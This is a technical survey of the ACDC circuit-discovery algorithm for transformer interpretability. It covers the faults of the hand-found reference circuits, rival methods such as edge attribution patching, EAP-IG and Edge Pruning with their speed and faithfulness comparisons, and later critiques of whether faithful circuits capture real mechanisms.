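Conmy and colleagues caution that the circuits people found by hand are unreliable benchmarks. None of the three reference circuits fully reproduces its model's behaviour. The docstring circuit scores wrong answers above correct ones. The indirect-object circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model, nearly eight times the threshold ACDC used to judge single edges in its main run. The Greater-Than circuit comes closest, with a KL divergence of 0.078 and a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for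 GPT-2 Small.

Conmy and colleagues also had to make their own choices about the reference circuits used to score ACDC. The manual study of indirect object identification describes links between groups of heads. They converted these links to edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next, then adding all the connections between those heads and the MLPs. This turned 26 heads into 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. For Greater-Than, they left connections out. The manual circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of certain middle-layer heads, and these would have made up more than half of the reference circuit, so they kept only the ones from early MLPs. ACDC's 26% recovery on that task would have been lower with the full list.

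*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang's group, in its manual study of indirect object identification, specified the connections in its circuit but tested the circuit by patching whole nodes. This test leaves every connection between the kept heads in place, including any that the circuit diagram omits, so it can make the diagram look more complete than it is.

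Later tests found different faults in the reference circuits used to grade ACDC. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compared several benchmark circuits with an ideal in which, among other things, a circuit contains nothing superfluous. The circuits from compiled models matched the ideal well. Those from trained models fell short of it, though they were far better than random subgraphs. For two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect, so an algorithm that correctly left out those edges would get a lower score. The docstring circuit passed the test for superfluous parts, so its fault is more likely to be that it lacks edges it should include.

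*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) supports that diagnosis. On docstring prompts held out from the search, the reference circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time, and several automatic methods found circuits that did better. An algorithm that scores low for matching the docstring reference circuit may therefore have found a better one. The Greater-Than reference circuit, by contrast, gave a valid completion 99.67% of the time.

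Circuits can also be judged by their faithfulness instead of by comparison with a known circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how faithful they are. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness, even when both have the same size and come from the same method.

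When ACDC's circuit differs from the one researchers found by hand, either could be wrong. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 count as errors on the indirect-object task because the manual study doesn't list them, but Wang's group may have overlooked them. Heimersheim and Janiak's first list of heads for the docstring task omitted head 1.0, which they later added and which ACDC found without being told of it.

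## How researchers received and tested ACDC

Researchers soon accepted that a program could do part of the search for circuits. They disagreed about whether ACDC's greedy search was the best method, and by 2026 several groups had found reasons to doubt that a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour is the mechanism behind it.

### What people did with it

In their hackathon project on gendered pronouns, Chris Mathwin and colleagues corrupted their prompts by replacing names such as "Dave" with "That person". One of the resulting circuits used 5% of the model's attention heads, counting each head separately at each token, and performed 65% as well as the full model, while another outperformed it.

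Conmy and colleagues included the project in their paper as an example of new research done with ACDC. At τ = 0.05, the circuit runs from heads 4.3 and 6.0 through MLP 7, at the word "is", to heads 9.7 and 10.9, which send the pronoun to the output. Mathwin's group then found that, in an ordinary run of the model, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name and heads 9.7 and 10.9 to "is", as the circuit implied. Conmy and colleagues add that simpler tools, such as saliency maps, could not have revealed the role of MLP 7.

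Within a weekend, ACDC gave a small team a hypothesis that they could check by other means. The evidence was thin, because the team worked with only five example sentences, according to Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the hackathon, liked the project but thought the 5% figure made the result look better than it was, because most tokens in the sentence probably don't matter to the task. Nanda would also have corrupted the prompts with a name of the opposite gender, because replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so the circuit may include heads that only detect that there is a name.

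Nanda later praised the ACDC paper and recorded a three-part video interview with Conmy about it. By October 2023 other researchers were using the algorithm alongside other methods. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compares ACDC with two other ways of finding the parts of GPT-2 Small that cause gender bias. All three methods selected attention heads mostly in the final layers. ACDC's selection overlapped most with that of causal mediation analysis, an older patching method. Attempts to reduce the bias through either set of heads gave similar results.

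David Atkinson valued the idea behind ACDC more than the algorithm. In the course notes by Atkinson and Prakash, which use the weaker scores from the paper's third version, Atkinson attributes ACDC's fame mainly to its framing, the claim that a program can discover circuits and that researchers can grade such programs against known circuits. Atkinson wrote in October 2024 that this claim had "held up reasonably well". The part about automation has held up better than the part about grading, because researchers have since found faults in the reference circuits.

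*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review co-written by Conmy, Heimersheim, Garriga-Alonso and Nanda, divides circuit discovery into five steps: the three that Conmy and colleagues set out, plus working out what each part of the circuit does and validating the explanation. The review concludes that automating all five steps as currently practised would still not produce satisfactory explanations, because the procedure has faults that a faster search would not fix. Heads and MLPs may be the wrong units for analysing a model. The tasks are also defined by people, and a circuit that matches the model's average performance on a task can match it poorly on individual prompts.

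Another obstacle is the difficulty of constructing good pairs of original and corrupted prompts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), this difficulty has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a standard set of tasks. The paper presents a software toolkit that uses templates to build such pairs from ordinary datasets.

### Replacing separate runs with gradients

The first major rival came from within the project. In October 2023 Conmy, with Aaquib Syed and Can Rager, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. It applies the formula behind HISP, one of the baselines in the ACDC paper, to edges instead of whole components. Suppose an edge carries the value *e* on the original prompt and *e*′ on the corrupted one, and *L* is the metric, such as the logit difference. Then, to a first approximation, patching the edge changes the metric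 by

Δ*L* ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*.

EAP assumes that the gradient ∂*L*/∂*e* is constant from *e* to *e*′. It averages each edge's score over the prompts, ranks the edges by the absolute value of that average and keeps the top *k*.

The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. The forward passes give *e* and *e*′ for every edge, and the backward pass gives the gradients. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, so the gradient is the same for all of those edges.

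Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids two of ACDC's problems. It scores every edge on the intact model, so the order of testing doesn't matter. And because it ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores, it can keep the negative name mover heads, which ACDC deletes when it measures error by logit difference.

But EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used each task's own metric instead.

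Syed and colleagues then compared how well EAP and ACDC matched the manual circuits on three of the tasks from the ACDC paper. In the version published in 2024, they report that EAP had the highest AUC on indirect objects and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on docstrings. EAP used a tiny fraction of the compute.

The result surprised them because EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures, and does so poorly. On the docstring task, they compared each edge's estimated effect with its actual effect when patched alone. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the size of the actual effects. EAP may still have done well because AUC depends only on the ranking of the edges, and a method can get the sizes badly wrong while ranking most of the reference edges above the rest.

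Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone. They recommended this combination for future work.

### Speed and faithfulness

Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, considered ACDC too slow for more than a few hundred prompts or for models with billions of parameters, and EAP too inaccurate. Their alternative, Edge Pruning, resembles Subnetwork Probing but learns a weight for every edge. It keeps the KL divergence low while pushing most of the weights to 0, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

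They compared the three methods on a harder version of the indirect-object task, with 30 sentence templates instead of the single template Conmy and colleagues had used. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges and ran on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL 0.92 in 5.2 hours | KL 0.88 in 11.3 hours | not run |
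| EAP | KL 3.47 in 21 seconds | KL 3.66 in 43 seconds | KL 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | KL 0.25 in 46 minutes | KL 0.22 in 49 minutes | KL 0.20 in 51 minutes |

With 200 prompts, EAP was about 900 times as fast as ACDC, but its circuit was much less faithful. Syed and colleagues ranked EAP above ACDC on the same task, but they scored the methods by how closely their circuits resembled the manual one. Neither circuit was good in absolute terms. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69.

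The gap was smaller on easier tasks. With a single template, Edge Pruning had no clear advantage over the other two methods until the circuits became very small. On Greater-Than, EAP performed better than ACDC in the smallest circuits.

To show that their method scales, Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. At the speed of the 200-prompt run above, ACDC would need about 26 days for that many edges, even if each run of the larger model took no longer than a run of the smaller one. Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. It needed 32 H100 GPUs, and the group managed to interpret only a small region of the circuit.

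ACDC can handle some billion-parameter models, contrary to earlier claims. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They treated each attention head's query, key and value as one input, which left 80,581 edges in the largest model, and used only 64 prompts for that model. The longest runs took about 3.5 hours. They used a newer implementation of ACDC because the original code failed on Pythia.

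Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that ACDC's circuits performed better than those of EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the original and corrupted values. They compared the methods on a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. In the four larger models, which had at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges kept 2–15%. They explain that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the top-ranked edges may not form a working path from input to output. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place, so it is less likely to keep a useful edge but delete the others that connect it to the input and output.

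This advantage doesn't hold on every task. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Chuqin Geng and colleagues set each method to produce circuits the same size as the reference circuit, then measured how often those circuits gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On indirect objects, EAP-IG averaged 98.1% and ACDC 94.7%. On Greater-Than, where they counted valid completions instead, EAP-IG averaged 99.7% and ACDC 98.7%. ACDC was slightly ahead on docstrings, with 36.0% against 34.5%, and on acronym completion, with 85.5% against 83.0%.

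ACDC's greedy search is still useful when a gradient method returns disconnected edges and the model is small enough for the search to be practical. It is no longer the best general-purpose method, since either EAP-IG or the weight-learning methods outperform it, depending on the test.

### Is a faithful circuit the mechanism?

Even if a search always found the most faithful subgraph, that subgraph might not be the only way the model performs the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in their copying task while keeping the task the same. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training data, added a mixed control set, and ran ACDC three times on each set in each of the five models, producing 75 circuits.

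Circuits for rare words were larger, and different bands produced different edges, so the circuits looked specialised. But edges found only with rare words also helped on common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC returns one of many workable subgraphs, so a difference between two circuits is not evidence that the model works in two different ways.

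To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where separate tests had confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, the procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The opposite error can also occur, with one circuit containing two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges. On their faithfulness scale, 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is the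 logit difference when every edge is patched.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on a mixture of both tasks' prompts scores at least as well on both tasks as the specialised circuits do. Only 2% of its edges appear in neither specialised circuit, which suggests that the search merged two mechanisms. A researcher who believed that the prompts all belonged to one task could not have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness score.

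Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within what researchers treat as a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants in up to three models. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on both variants in only 43, one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7. A circuit failed on a variant if it scored below that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Some failures were therefore slight, but others were large. For example, one entity-binding circuit scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first item in the list and 0.27 when it concerned the eighth.

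In the indirect-object task on GPT-2 Small, the best-known test of ACDC, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. The indirect-object circuit may therefore be specific to one set of sentence templates. All nine pairs transferred both ways in a task of continuing a repeated sequence, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' result on a similar copying task.

Rai and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and a method that patches each edge separately, but not ACDC's greedy search. ACDC is open to the same problem because it also averages its error over all the prompts and returns a single circuit. Rai and colleagues address the problem by grouping prompts according to which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. Paraphrasing the prompts also changed EAP-IG's circuits markedly, according to a finding cited in *Certified Circuits* (2026).

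Geng and colleagues questioned the faithfulness score. They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and an edge-based version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times each on 14 tasks. Within each method and task, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size, checking which circuit had the lower KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts and which more often gave the full model's answer on another 100. They counted a pair as misranked when the two tests disagreed.

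On the four tasks in ordinary language models, KL divergence misranked 20.6% of the pairs from ACDC, compared with 13.2% to 24.4% for the other methods. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. The misrankings also made little difference here. In ACDC's misranked pairs, the circuit that KL divergence ranked higher matched the model's answers an average of 0.87 percentage points less often than the other circuit. With zeros in place of corrupted values, ACDC's misranking rate rose to 39.9% and the average difference to 1.4 points.

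The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves by swapping components in and out of the reference circuits. On Greater-Than with zero patching, KL divergence misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 points on average. This supports Conmy and colleagues' earlier warning against zero patching.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the patching. Patching replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, so a circuit can score well because the replacements do little to disrupt it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, KL divergence then ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 combinations of edges for each pair, which made success easier, but they counted a combination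 only if it also worked on prompts they had not used to find it. In 60 of the pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough.

A better search algorithm would not remove this problem, because it would still rely on a flawed score. ACDC may be especially vulnerable because it uses KL divergence to decide whether to keep each edge, and it makes each decision in a network that its earlier deletions have already altered.
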